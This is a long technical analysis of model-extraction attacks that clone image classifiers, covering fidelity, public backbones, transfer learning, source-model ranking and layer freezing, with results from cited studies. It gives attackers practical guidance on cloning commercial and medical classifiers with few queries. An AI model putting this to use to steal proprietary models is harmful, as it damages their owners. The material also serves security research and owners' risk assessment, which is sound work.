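The limit on fidelity follows from a line of arithmetic:

$$F - V = (F-J) - (V-J)$$

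The first bracket is the share of images on which the clone repeats the victim's mistake, and the second is the share that the victim classifies correctly but the clone gets wrong. Fidelity exceeds the victim's accuracy only if the first is larger. An accurate victim makes few mistakes and a clone repeats only some of them, so the first bracket stays small.

A clone's fidelity can exceed its victim's accuracy, and a perfect copy would have a fidelity of 100%. One clone in the study, a pretrained ResNet-34, repeated the SimpleNet victim's mistakes on 1.60% of the images and misclassified another 1.41% that the victim got right, so its fidelity of 91.95% was 0.19 points above the victim's accuracy. The limit is a pattern seen in ordinary training, and attackers who find a better way to learn the victim's mistakes could exceed it.

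Training clones on more of the victim's labels did little to make them copy its mistakes. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, the share of mistakes that ResNet-18 clones copied from a ResNet-34 trained from scratch fell from 41% to 30%. For clones of the pretrained victim, the share rose only from 40% to 44%. Many of these shared mistakes are probably on images that most networks get wrong. An attacker who needs high fidelity therefore does better against an accurate victim, which makes fewer mistakes.

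### What the public backbones of 2025 and 2026 change

There are now better free starting points than a ResNet with ImageNet weights. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) tested newer backbones on 11 datasets, including ImageNet, car models, flowers, satellite images and textures. It used linear probing with 1 to 16 labelled images per class.

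The DINOv3 backbone was trained on images alone, while CLIP and the newer PE-Core were trained on web images and their captions. CLIP and PE-Core turn pictures and text into features that can be compared with each other. An attacker can therefore use the features of a phrase like "a photo of a magnolia" as a first classifier for magnolias, before labelling any pictures. The table gives mean accuracy over the 11 datasets, in percent.

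| Frozen backbone | No images | 1 per class | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet | – | 51.7 | 60.0 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 77.6 |
| DINOv3, medium size | – | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 |
| CLIP, with class names | 65.3 | 71.1 | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| PE-Core-L, with class names | 83.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 91.4 |

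DINOv3 did better with four images per class than the older label-trained transformer did with 16. PE-Core-L did better with no images than DINOv3 did with eight per class. PE-Core-L is also a larger network, but a medium-sized PE-Core reached 82.7% with one image per class. After the backbone had processed the images, training the classifier took a tenth of a second on average.

Bensaid and colleagues work out how many labelled images a class name is worth. Their model extends the idea of class centres. The images of a class scatter around an unknown centre with variance σ², and the encoded class name t is another noisy measurement of that centre, with variance τ². If the attacker has n labelled images with average features x̄, the best estimate of the centre is

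$$\hat m = \frac{n\bar x + \kappa t}{n+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The class name therefore counts as κ extra labelled images. κ is larger when the backbone scatters a class's images widely, and smaller when the name lies far from the images. The best value of κ was about 4 for CLIP and 8 for PE-Core. With κ = 8, the name has 8/9 of the weight when there is one labelled image and a third of the weight when there are 16. For a task with 100 classes, the list of class names is worth roughly 800 labelled images, and attackers can often copy that list from a product page.

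Class names help only if they describe what the images show, so a factory's internal defect codes would probably help very little. The benefit also depends on how well the backbone connects text with images. When Bensaid and colleagues used DINOv2 with a small text component trained on 12 million captions, a class name helped only about as much as one labelled image.

Some tasks need very little labelled data. With one labelled image per class, PE-Core-L recognised 96.5% of flowers, 93.9% of car models and 86.4% of satellite images. At one image per class, an attacker would need 196 labelled training images for the car task and ten for the satellite task. For pet breeds, accuracy stayed near 96% when the number of images per class rose from one to 16.

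Results for sea animals support the same conclusion. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) reports 91.8% accuracy for a linear classifier trained on frozen DINOv3 features from all the training images. With eight images per category, the classifier recognised octopuses about as well as ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained on the full dataset. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed octopuses and false alarms, were 0.762 and 0.750 respectively. This comparison covers only one category, and octopuses are distinctive animals, so the result may not hold for other categories.

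The newer backbones also raise the maximum accuracy a clone can reach. *DINOv3* reports that its seven-billion-weight model gets 99.6% on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier, which is higher than any of the ResNet clones. That classifier was not trained on a small dataset, so the score doesn't show how few images would be enough.

Public benchmarks may overstate how well these models perform. DINOv2's pretraining data included web images chosen for their resemblance to the training pictures of nine of the 11 datasets, though near-copies of the test pictures were removed. DINOv3's data was collected in a similar way, but its list of seed datasets is unpublished and no removal of near-copies is documented. Web-SSL, a larger model trained without this kind of targeted collection, reached 51.3% with one image per class and 82.0% with 16, compared with DINOv3's 62.0% and 86.2%. The two models differ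 in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of targeted collection. Still, a victim model with an obscure private task may be harder to clone than a flower classifier, because the public model's pretraining data will include fewer pictures like those used in the task.

### Tasks that still need many labels

Aircraft models and textures were difficult even for PE-Core-L. On aircraft, its accuracy was 70.3% with one image per class and 82.3% with 16. The largest DINOv3 reached 88.2% without a few-shot limit, so more labels would probably help. On textures, PE-Core-L's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 82.3% over the same range. More labels may add little here, since *Task Matrices* (2025) reports only 83.5% for DINOv3 with linear probing and 84.5% with full fine-tuning, also without a few-shot limit. Either the texture classes overlap or current backbones don't capture the differences between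 them.

Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, tested a wider range of tasks with exactly 1,000 labelled images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. Unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiments above, the validation images counted towards the budget. The best single backbone on average was DINOv2, to which the researchers added small trainable modules. Its scores varied enormously between tasks:

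| Task | Accuracy with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|
| Flower species | 99.7% |
| Satellite images | 96.9% |
| Pet breeds | 93.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% |
| Grades of diabetic eye disease | 73.9% |
| Distance to the nearest object in computer-drawn scenes | 61.5% |
| Orientation of a simple shape | 57.8% |
| Horizontal viewing angle of a toy | 43.9% |

The last three tasks depend on where objects are and which way they face. Backbones trained to recognise objects may discard some of this information, because a cup has the same label from every side. None of the four backbones in the study got above 44% on viewing angle. The experiment stopped at 1,000 images, so it doesn't show whether 10,000 would be enough.

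Cloning fails differently on eye disease, where years of progress in public backbones have barely helped the attacker. DINOv2 reaches 73.9%, almost the same as the 73.7% that Ramtoula and colleagues report for an older transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with only a new linear head. This fits the earlier *Knockoff Nets* experiments, in which eye-disease clones also fell far short of their victims.

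On house numbers, the obstacle is the frozen backbone. The same older transformer reached only 36.0% with 1,000 labels when the researchers trained just a new head. *Task Matrices* reports 66.9% for DINOv3 with linear probing and 97% with full fine-tuning. The features that separate a cat from a dog evidently don't separate a 3 from an 8 well enough, and an attacker who keeps the backbone frozen won't fix that by collecting a few more digits.

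Low resolution is another weak spot. Hajal, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *Low-Budget Active Learning through Entropic Optimal Transport*, used DINOv3 for ordinary photographs but preferred a different model for 32 × 32 pixel images of house numbers and of stomach tissue under a microscope. They fine-tuned it with SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture and needs no labels. An algorithm then chose a few images that together represented the whole collection, and only those received labels. With ten labelled images, a linear classifier separated normal from abnormal tissue with about 86% accuracy. An earlier method based on colour statistics needed the full labelled dataset to match that. An attacker would still have to collect thousands of unlabelled tissue images, but would need a pathologist to label only ten of them.

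## How do the source model and the target task change the result?

A public source model can improve a clone greatly or hardly at all, depending on the task. In one experiment on everyday objects, a clone that started from ImageNet weights reached 78% accuracy, while the same network starting from random weights reached 20%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Ahamed and colleagues trained clones from random weights with 5,000 queries and came within two percentage points of the victims' accuracy, which left little room for any source model to help. Most tasks fall between these two cases, and for them the choice of source matters.

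### ImageNet weights against random weights

The 78% and 20% figures come from *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, in which Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) repeated the *Knockoff Nets* attack with different starting weights. Their first victim was a ResNet-34 that classified Caltech-256 objects with 78.4% accuracy. They sent it 10,000 Caltech-256 images and trained clones on the soft labels it returned. They then tried more accurate victims and larger query budgets.

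| Victim (accuracy) | Images sent | Clone | Starting weights | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 (78.4%) | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 78.1% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 (78.4%) | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | ResNet-34 | random | 20.1% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 (78.4%) | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | ResNet-50 | random | 21.1% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 (78.4%) | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | ResNet-18 | random | 21.8% |
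| Caltech-256, ResNet-50 (85.2%) | 10,000 from Caltech-256 | ResNet-18 | random | 22.4% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-50 (85.2%) | 100,000 from ImageNet | ResNet-18 | random | 29.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (84.5%) | 100,000 from ImageNet | ResNet-18 | random | 23.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (84.5%) | 100,000 from ImageNet | ResNet-50 | random | 18.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (84.5%) | 1,000,000 from ImageNet | ResNet-50 | random | 77.8% |

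Without pretrained weights, changing the architecture or using a better victim model helped little, and ten times as many queries raised accuracy on Caltech-256 to only 29.7%. The 58-point gap between the two ResNet-34 clones is far larger than the 14-point gap that Ahamed and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images. The number of classes probably explains part of the difference. Ten thousand images over 256 categories give about 39 per class, whereas 5,000 images over CIFAR-10's ten classes give 500.

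Zhang and colleagues suggest that starting a clone from ImageNet weights does more than supply good features. If the victim started from the same weights, the clone already has much in common with it. This is plausible, but their experiment can't separate that advantage from ordinary feature reuse, because it has no clone pretrained on a different dataset and no clone trained on correct labels instead of the victim's answers.

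Much of a large architecture's value to an attacker lies in its pretrained weights. A larger network is often the better clone when it has them, but with random starting weights, ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50 both times the table compares them on the same victim and budget. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Ahamed and colleagues showed a similar pattern. With 5,000 queries and random starting weights, a basic convolutional network reached 53 to 60% and a ResNet about 52%, each attacking victims of its own type. Only the pretrained ResNet did better than the basic network.

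Zhang and colleagues also tested architecture on FashionMNIST with an attacker who had no images and sent the victim white noise. The clone that matched the victim's architecture was the most accurate against each of the three victims, scoring 40.9% against the next-best clone's 28.1%, 62.6% against 25.1%, and 23.7% against 15.8%. They nevertheless conclude that matching isn't reliably best. An attacker with real images and a good source model has less reason to match the victim's architecture.

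### A CIFAR-10 model as the source

ImageNet is a broad dataset, so success with it doesn't show how well a narrower source would work. In *DeepObfuscation*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2018) transferred a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 to STL-10, which has only 500 labelled training images per class. They were studying an attacker who extracts the owner's network from a device, so their source was not a public model, but the training would be the same with a public CIFAR-10 model.

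| Training on STL-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch, on STL-10 alone | 58.67% |
| CIFAR-10 backbone frozen, new head | 72.91% |
| CIFAR-10 backbone, full fine-tuning | 77.94% |

The frozen backbone accounted for about 14 of the 19 points gained, and fine-tuning it added the other five. The source model was trained on 50,000 tiny images, a small dataset by current standards, but its task was very close to the target task. Nine of STL-10's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10 (STL-10 has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs), so the backbone had already learned to separate most of the target classes.

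Xu and colleagues also transferred a CIFAR-10 model to CIFAR-100, which has different classes, this time using a version of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network. Training from scratch gave 58.49% accuracy and transfer gave 67.95%, about half the gain on STL-10. The different classes are a likely reason for the smaller gain, but CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many training images as STL-10, so a source model has less room to improve accuracy.

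### Four sources against commercial services

In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing the cloning attack on every combination of source model and target task. They attacked classifiers on commercial platforms for four tasks: recognizing traffic signs, flowers, facial emotions and offensive images. For each task, they compared four public source models, always including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNet-50, all pretrained on ImageNet. The fourth was usually a modified VGG19, but for emotions it was VGGFace, a network pretrained to tell 2,622 people apart.

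The attack froze the convolutional layers and retrained only the last few layers on the services' outputs, so the quality of the source model's features mattered a lot. AlexNet, the oldest and simplest of the networks, gave the least accurate clones on all four tasks. VGGFace gave the best clones of the emotion service, one of which reached 70.76% accuracy with 2,000 queries, compared with the service's 72.10%.

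VGGFace and VGG19 have similar architectures, so VGGFace probably did better because it was pretrained on faces. This is a little surprising, because a network that identifies people should give the same answer whether they smile or frown. VGGFace could therefore have discarded the information that an emotion classifier needs, but it evidently kept enough.

Yu and colleagues advise attackers to pick a source model that is complex and relevant to the task. Their results support the advice about relevance for only one task, because they didn't try VGGFace on flowers or traffic signs, where it might have done badly. They also didn't vary which layers they retrained, so it's unclear whether full fine-tuning would have made up for a weaker source.

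### What makes a source useful

A source can be close to the target because its images look similar or because its classes require similar distinctions. House-number images are ordinary street photographs, but reading the numbers requires different distinctions from recognising objects. STL-10 is close to CIFAR-10 in both respects.

The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) describes a controlled test of how the similarity between source and target affects transfer. Yosinski and colleagues split the ImageNet classes into two closely related groups and, separately, into two groups that were as different as possible. For each split, they pretrained AlexNet on one group, copied some of its layers and trained the network on the other. The later layers transferred less well between the dissimilar groups. This is what we would expect if the network reuses features, since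 the later layers are more specialised.

A broad pretraining dataset can partly make up for not being close to the target task, because a larger and more varied collection is more likely to contain something like the target. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) compared 16 ImageNet networks on 12 datasets and found that ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on the new tasks, with a correlation of 0.99 for linear probing and 0.96 for full fine-tuning. But on two datasets that require fine distinctions, one of car models and one of aircraft models, pretraining on ImageNet gave little benefit over training from scratch.

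For cars, that limit came from the source model, not the task. In tests by Bensaid and colleagues, PE-Core-L recognised nearly all the car models from one labelled image of each. Its training on captioned web images probably helped, since people who post pictures of cars often name the model. DINOv3, which was trained without labels, also beat the label-trained transformer in those tests, so a good source model doesn't have to be trained on labels.

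Cloning experiments show a similar pattern, although less clearly. In one set of comparisons in *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), clones with backbones pretrained on ImageNet scored 67 to 80%, and those with backbones pretrained on larger collections scored 86 to 97%. But each victim had the same backbone as its clone, so the comparisons don't separate the effect of changing the clone's backbone from the effect of changing the victim's.

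A high score on the source task is a less reliable guide to transfer accuracy within a single training run. *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?* (2021) compares versions of the same network saved at different points in pretraining. The version with the best source accuracy was not always the best starting point. Transfer accuracy tended to drop when the learning rate did, which suggests that the last small adjustments fit the network to its source task and make it less suited to others. The effect was greatest when the target dataset was small. This is consistent with the results of Kornblith and colleagues, who compared finished networks with each other. Most attackers can't start from an earlier version, since developers usually publish only the finished one.

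Low-resolution target images can cancel the benefit of a well-matched source model. A standard ResNet shrinks an image's height and width by a factor of 32, so a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph ends up as a 7 × 7 grid of features to average over. A 96 × 96 picture from STL-10 leaves a 3 × 3 grid, and a 32 × 32 picture from CIFAR-10 leaves a single position. Vision transformers have a similar problem. If the network cuts images into 16-pixel squares, a 224 × 224 photograph becomes 196 squares and a CIFAR-10 picture only four.

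Enlarging the small pictures restores the grid and brings objects closer to the size at which the network learned them. It can't restore detail, and it multiplies the number of pixels to process by 49. One attacker may enlarge the images, while another feeds them in as they are or changes the first layers. This is one reason clones on CIFAR-10 can differ widely even when they nominally start from the same source model.

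### Medical images and other hard targets

Medical images look different from web photographs, and classifying them depends on different distinctions. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, attacked RadFormer, a classifier that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. The attacker had about 15,800 frames from public ultrasound videos and sent 5,000 of them to RadFormer, which returned hard labels.

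The attacker first trained a clone on the 5,000 answers and used it to produce soft labels for the frames they hadn't sent. The final clone started from ImageNet weights and trained on both sets, using a slowly updated average of its own weights. The table shows the results when the attacker chose the 5,000 frames at random.

| Final clone | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 77.05% | 77.05% |
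| ResNet-50 | 71.31% | 74.59% |
| Inception-v3 | 70.49% | 72.13% |
| ViT | 65.57% | 72.13% |

The victim's accuracy was 90.16%, so the best clone fell 13 points short. DeiT and ViT, both transformers, came first and last, so "use a transformer" is poor advice for this task. Some of the order may be luck, since Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 differ by one correct prediction. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/122, which implies a test set of about 122 images and a standard error of roughly four points.

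Raj and colleagues stress that the best clone beat two radiologists, whose accuracies were 70.0% and 68.3%. This comparison makes the clone sound more useful than the 13-point gap does, but a buyer choosing between the clone and the original would still prefer the original. The study didn't test a clone with random starting weights or one pretrained on medical images, so it can't show how much ImageNet pretraining helped or whether a closer source would have closed the gap. ImageNet pretraining probably did help, as it did on the small medical datasets in Matsoukas and colleagues' study.

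A target can also be hard when it is close to the source. In *SecurityNet* (2023), a study of attacks on public models, clones of ImageNet classifiers averaged 36.3% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for their victims, although the attacker held part of the victims' training data. Even when the victim exceeded 75%, the clone rarely got above 40%. A task with 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog, needs a lot of examples. (In practice nobody needs to clone an ImageNet classifier, since good ones are free.)

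### When a source does more harm than good

Researchers call it negative transfer when a pretrained start gives a worse result than a random one. For a fixed architecture, training set and test set, the gain from a source is

$$G = A_{\text{source}} - A_{\text{random}}$$

where the two terms are the clone's accuracies with pretrained and with random starting weights. Transfer is negative if G is below zero. The comparison is fair only if the attacker tunes the learning rate and training time separately for each start, because settings that suit pretrained weights can cripple a random start, and the reverse.

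How a source model can harm the result is easiest to understand when the backbone stays frozen. Suppose the source model learned to recognise fruit regardless of colour, and the target task is to separate ripe tomatoes from green ones. If the features hold no information about colour, the two classes overlap in feature space and no head can separate them. A small network trained from scratch could solve the task with a few examples.

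In the *Task Matrices* results for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a linear probe on frozen DINOv3 features scored far below ordinary networks trained from scratch on the full dataset, which exceed 90%. DINOv3 did well on the same task after full fine-tuning, so the pretrained weights were a good starting point and the low score came from freezing them.

Negative transfer looks much rarer with full fine-tuning, at least for broad sources. In all ten medical comparisons by Matsoukas and colleagues, ImageNet weights did better than ordinary random weights, although the smallest gain, for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, was only 0.004. In Ahamed and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained clone also had the better average on both datasets at every budget. But these experiments all used popular general-purpose sources, and a model pretrained on a narrow collection could do worse.

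A source model can also be only partly useful. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* describes target datasets on which an Inception v4 network did better after researchers replaced the pretrained weights in several later layers, or whole blocks of layers, with random ones. The pretrained weights in those layers hurt performance, though the network as a whole may still have been useful. An attacker can check for either problem by training one clone from random weights and comparing validation scores.

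### Ranking sources before training

Public collections hold thousands of models, and fine-tuning every one would be tedious. Transferability scores are formulas that rank source models without training a clone, using a single pass of each model over the attacker's labelled images.

Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020) proposed one of the best known in *LEEP*. It treats the source model's old classes as clues to the new ones. A model trained on dogs and trucks has no class for wolves, but if it calls most wolves dogs, its answers still separate wolves from buses. Write s_z(x) for the probability that the source model gives to source class z on image x. With n labelled images, first estimate how often each target class y goes with each source class z:

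$$\hat P(y,z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} s_z(x_i) \qquad\qquad \hat P(y\mid z)=\frac{\hat P(y,z)}{\sum_{y'}\hat P(y',z)}$$

Then use these estimates to predict the target labels, and average the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one:

$$\text{LEEP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(\sum_z \hat P(y_i\mid z)\,s_z(x_i)\right)$$

The score is zero for perfect predictions and negative otherwise. For example, suppose a source model has two classes, dog and truck, and there are four target images, two of wolves and two of buses.

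| Image | Source: dog | Source: truck | Probability of the correct target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 |
| wolf 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| bus 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 |
| bus 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 |

The 0.8 and 0.2 come from the first step. The joint estimate for wolf and dog is (0.9 + 0.7)/4 = 0.4, and for bus and dog it is (0.3 + 0.1)/4 = 0.1. An image that the source calls a dog is therefore a wolf with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. By symmetry, an image that it calls a truck is a wolf with probability 0.2. The score is

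$$\text{LEEP}=\frac{2\log 0.74+2\log 0.62}{4}\approx -0.39$$

The names of the source model's classes don't matter as long as its predictions separate the target classes. A source that labels every wolf a truck and every bus a dog, with full confidence, gets a perfect score of 0. A source that assigns 50–50 probabilities to every image scores log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and so does one that labels every image a dog with 90% confidence.

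LEEP can be unreliable for an attacker with little data, because it estimates probabilities and tests them on the same images. For example, if the attacker has ten images and a source model with 1,000 classes assigns each image entirely to a different class, the estimated probability of each image's target label given its source class is one. The LEEP score is then zero, its maximum, even though the source model hasn't grouped images of the same target class together. LEEP also needs a source model with a classification head, which DINOv3 and many other recent backbones don't have.

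You, Liu and colleagues (2021) avoid the second problem in *LogME*, which works on features. It asks how probable the target labels are under a linear model of those features, averaged over all possible heads instead of only the best one. For features F, labels y for one class and head weights w,

$$\text{LogME}=\frac{1}{n}\max_{\alpha,\beta}\,\log\int p(y\mid F,w,\beta)\,p(w\mid\alpha)\,dw$$

where α controls how large the head's weights are likely to be and β how noisy the labels are. The final score is the mean over classes. Averaging over heads penalises a source whose features fit the labels only with one very particular choice of weights, which protects somewhat against overfitting.

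"LEEP: A New Measure to Evaluate Transferability of Learned Representations" reports that, for transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-100, LEEP's correlation with real transfer accuracy was up to 30% higher than the best earlier score's. "LogME: Practical Assessment of Pre-trained Models for Transfer Learning" reports that computing LogME was up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning the candidate models.

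Later tests are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) measures how well such scores rank a set of models, using a weighted version of Kendall's tau. The unweighted version is the share of model pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. Three models form three pairs, so one wrongly ranked pair gives 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. The weighted version counts mistakes near the top of the list more heavily. LogME's performance depended strongly on the dataset used to pretrain the candidates, and for some targets the scores worked better on models pretrained on something other than ImageNet. A measure based on Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, gave steadier results. An attacker choosing among downloaded models with different pretraining datasets can't assume that a score tested on ImageNet models will rank them correctly.

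An attacker with a few thousand images or fewer can choose a source model more simply. Training takes so little compute at this scale that they can linearly probe a dozen candidates and fully fine-tune the best two or three. With 200 validation images and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the attacker can reject a bad source but can't reliably choose between two good ones.

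All of this assumes that the attacker knows the target task. If the victim is an undocumented black box, the attacker can infer the task from its answers. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*, sent images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to a CIFAR-10 classifier and recorded which classes consistently received the same label. The classifier labelled 94% of airliners, 92% of wings and 74% of hammerhead sharks "airplane". The method discarded the sharks because they are far from aircraft in ImageNet's tree of categories. A clone trained on images chosen this way reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for one trained on the same small number of images from Caltech-101, an older collection of object photographs. This comparison did not vary the source model, but an attacker who has identified the task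 can also look for a more specialised one.

### Overlap between pretraining and test data

Many benchmark results flatter the clone because its source has already trained on similar images, or on the very same ones. If a share q of the test images was in the pretraining data, and the clone gets a₁ of those and a₀ of the others right, its measured accuracy is

$$A = q\,a_1+(1-q)\,a_0$$

which exceeds a₀ by q(a₁ − a₀). With a tenth of the test images in the pretraining data, 99% accuracy on those and 80% on the rest, the clone scores 81.9%. Exact copies therefore have to be common to distort a result badly.

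Shared categories can do more, because they help on every image of the class. An ImageNet backbone has trained on many pictures of the objects in Caltech-256, whether or not the same photographs appear in both. The original *Knockoff Nets* results give a rough idea of the size of this effect:

| Target | Categories also in ImageNet | Clone's accuracy as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 42% | 96% |
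| Indoor-67 | 15% | 89% |
| CUB-200 | 1% | 89% |
| Eye-disease grades | none | 82% |

The order is what one would expect, but the four targets also differ in difficulty, so these results can't establish the cause. Indoor scenes and birds have about the same result even though their overlaps differ.

On a poster about their own version of the attack, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) list two related limitations: the victim and clone were pretrained on the same dataset, and the query images overlapped with the victims' training data. Oliynyk and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier experiments in which the clone was pretrained partly on the victim's own training images, which gave it access to some of the private data before the attack began.

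This is hard to correct for because of the benchmarks the field uses. At least 20 of the 47 papers in the 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier, and every class in CIFAR-10 has close relatives in ImageNet. STL-10 is an even worse test of an ImageNet source model, because its pictures come from ImageNet. The *DeepObfuscation* experiment avoids that problem because its source model was trained on CIFAR-10, which shares STL-10's classes but not its photographs.

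High benchmark scores can be realistic despite the overlap. If a company's private classifier sorts furniture or flowers, the attacker's source model will have trained on many images of both, so the scores fairly reflect the owner's risk. An owner with a less common task can get a better estimate by fine-tuning a current public backbone on a few hundred of the company's own labelled images and measuring how close it comes to the private model.

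## Which layers should be trained, and when does it matter?

With 1,000 labelled images, the choice of which layers to train can change a clone's accuracy by anywhere from one to almost fifty percentage points. Training only a new head works well if the public backbone already separates the target classes, but fails badly otherwise. Training every layer can improve unsuitable features, but it can also damage good ones when images are scarce. For current vision transformers, freezing the backbone and adding small trainable modules is usually the safest first choice.

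Most of the evidence comes from ordinary transfer learning, with no victim model. It applies directly to a data-only attacker because they run the same training.

### Where the weights are

A ResNet-18 backbone has a first convolution followed by four stages, which many papers call blocks. Each stage has twice as many channels as the one before it, and so roughly four times as many weights.

| Part, from input to output | Weights (millions) | Share of the backbone |
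|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| Stage 1 | 0.15 | 1.3% |
| Stage 2 | 0.53 | 4.7% |
| Stage 3 | 2.10 | 18.8% |
| Stage 4 | 8.39 | 75.1% |

Training only the last block here still updates three quarters of the backbone's weights. With 1,000 images, that is about 8,400 trained weights per image, compared with 11,200 for full fine-tuning. Freezing the first three stages keeps their features intact, but it does little to reduce the number of weights that can overfit. In a standard vision transformer, by contrast, the layers are all the same size, so the last three of twelve hold only about a quarter of the weights.

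| What the attacker trains, besides the head | What it saves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (linear probing) | nearly all the computation for training the backbone | the features lack what the task needs |
| The last blocks | computation in the frozen early layers | the images look too unfamiliar to the early layers |
| Early blocks | very few weights to train, but little computation | the later features don't suit the new classes |
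| All layers (full fine-tuning) | nothing | scarce images, or test images unlike the training images |
| Adapters or LoRA | weights to train and store, but little memory | some tasks on which full fine-tuning learns more |

Training only a few weights can still take a lot of memory and computation. Training sends corrections backwards from the head, and the computer has to store intermediate results for the layers they pass through. Corrections to an early block must pass through all the later ones, even if those stay frozen. Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025), in *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, measured resource use on VMamba-B, a recent backbone with about 88 million weights, using DTD, a dataset of 47 kinds of texture.

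| Method | Weights trained | Graphics memory | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 48,175 | 11.2 GB | 36.1 s |
| LoRA | 740,911 | 67.5 GB | 45.0 s |
| Full fine-tuning | 87,601,967 | 72.3 GB | 49.2 s |

LoRA trained less than 1% of the weights but used 93% of the memory, although the researchers suspect their LoRA code was poorly optimised for this architecture. All three runs are cheap, so an attacker whose graphics card has enough memory can choose the most accurate method.

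### From general features to specific ones

The habit of freezing early layers owes much to an experiment by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*. They randomly divided ImageNet's classes into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. They trained an eight-layer network on A, copied and froze its first n layers, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights, for every n from 1 to 7. As a control, they repeated the procedure with layers copied from a network trained on B.

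Layers 1 and 2 from A worked almost perfectly for B. Layer 3 caused a slight loss of accuracy, and layers 4 to 7 a larger one. The control showed that this loss had two causes. The first was that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in the original training. Cutting the network in the middle broke this match, and training new upper layers didn't restore it, so accuracy fell even when the frozen layers came from B's own network. The second cause was features that were too specific to A's classes. These accounted for most of the loss at layers 6 and 7, where the broken match mattered less.

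With seven layers frozen, accuracy dropped by 8% when features were transferred between the random halves and by 25% when they were transferred between man-made and natural objects. Features from the more distant task were still better than random ones.

On the random halves, both losses disappeared when the copied layers were also trained. These networks scored 1.6 points higher on average than networks trained on B from scratch. But they were trained on hundreds of thousands of target images, so full fine-tuning carried little risk of overfitting. A cloner with 1,000 images can't assume the risk is that low.

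### More target data, fewer pretrained layers

Fazla, Guzman Piedrahita and Manekar (2024) varied the amount of target data in *Exploring Layer Freezing in Transfer Learning*, a master's project at the University of Zurich. They pretrained a network with six convolutional layers, froze the first few, gave the others random weights and trained them on between 0.1% and 100% of the target images. The table shows how many frozen layers gave the best accuracy.

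| Source and target | 0.1% to 10% of the target data | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, between animals and vehicles | 4 or 5 | 2 | 1 |
| The same split, in the opposite direction | 5, then 4 | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, both groups mixed | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST digits to FashionMNIST clothing | 4 or 5 | 2 to 4 | 0 or 1 |
| FashionMNIST clothing to MNIST digits | 4 or 5, then 2 or 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST, five digits to the other five | 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
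| FashionMNIST, mostly garments to footwear | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |

In most rows, the best network keeps fewer pretrained layers as the target data grows. New layers can't learn good features from few images, so even poorly matched pretrained layers are better, but with many images the network can learn features that suit the target better. In the mixed CIFAR-10 experiment, freezing five layers beat training from scratch by 22 points with 0.1% of the data, but did worse with half the data or more. The footwear task is the clear exception.

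The results for large amounts of data are statistically weak. Fazla and colleagues repeated those runs only five times and compared them with a signed-rank test. With five pairs, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, so no difference could reach the usual 0.05 threshold. The trend is still credible because it appears in several experiments.

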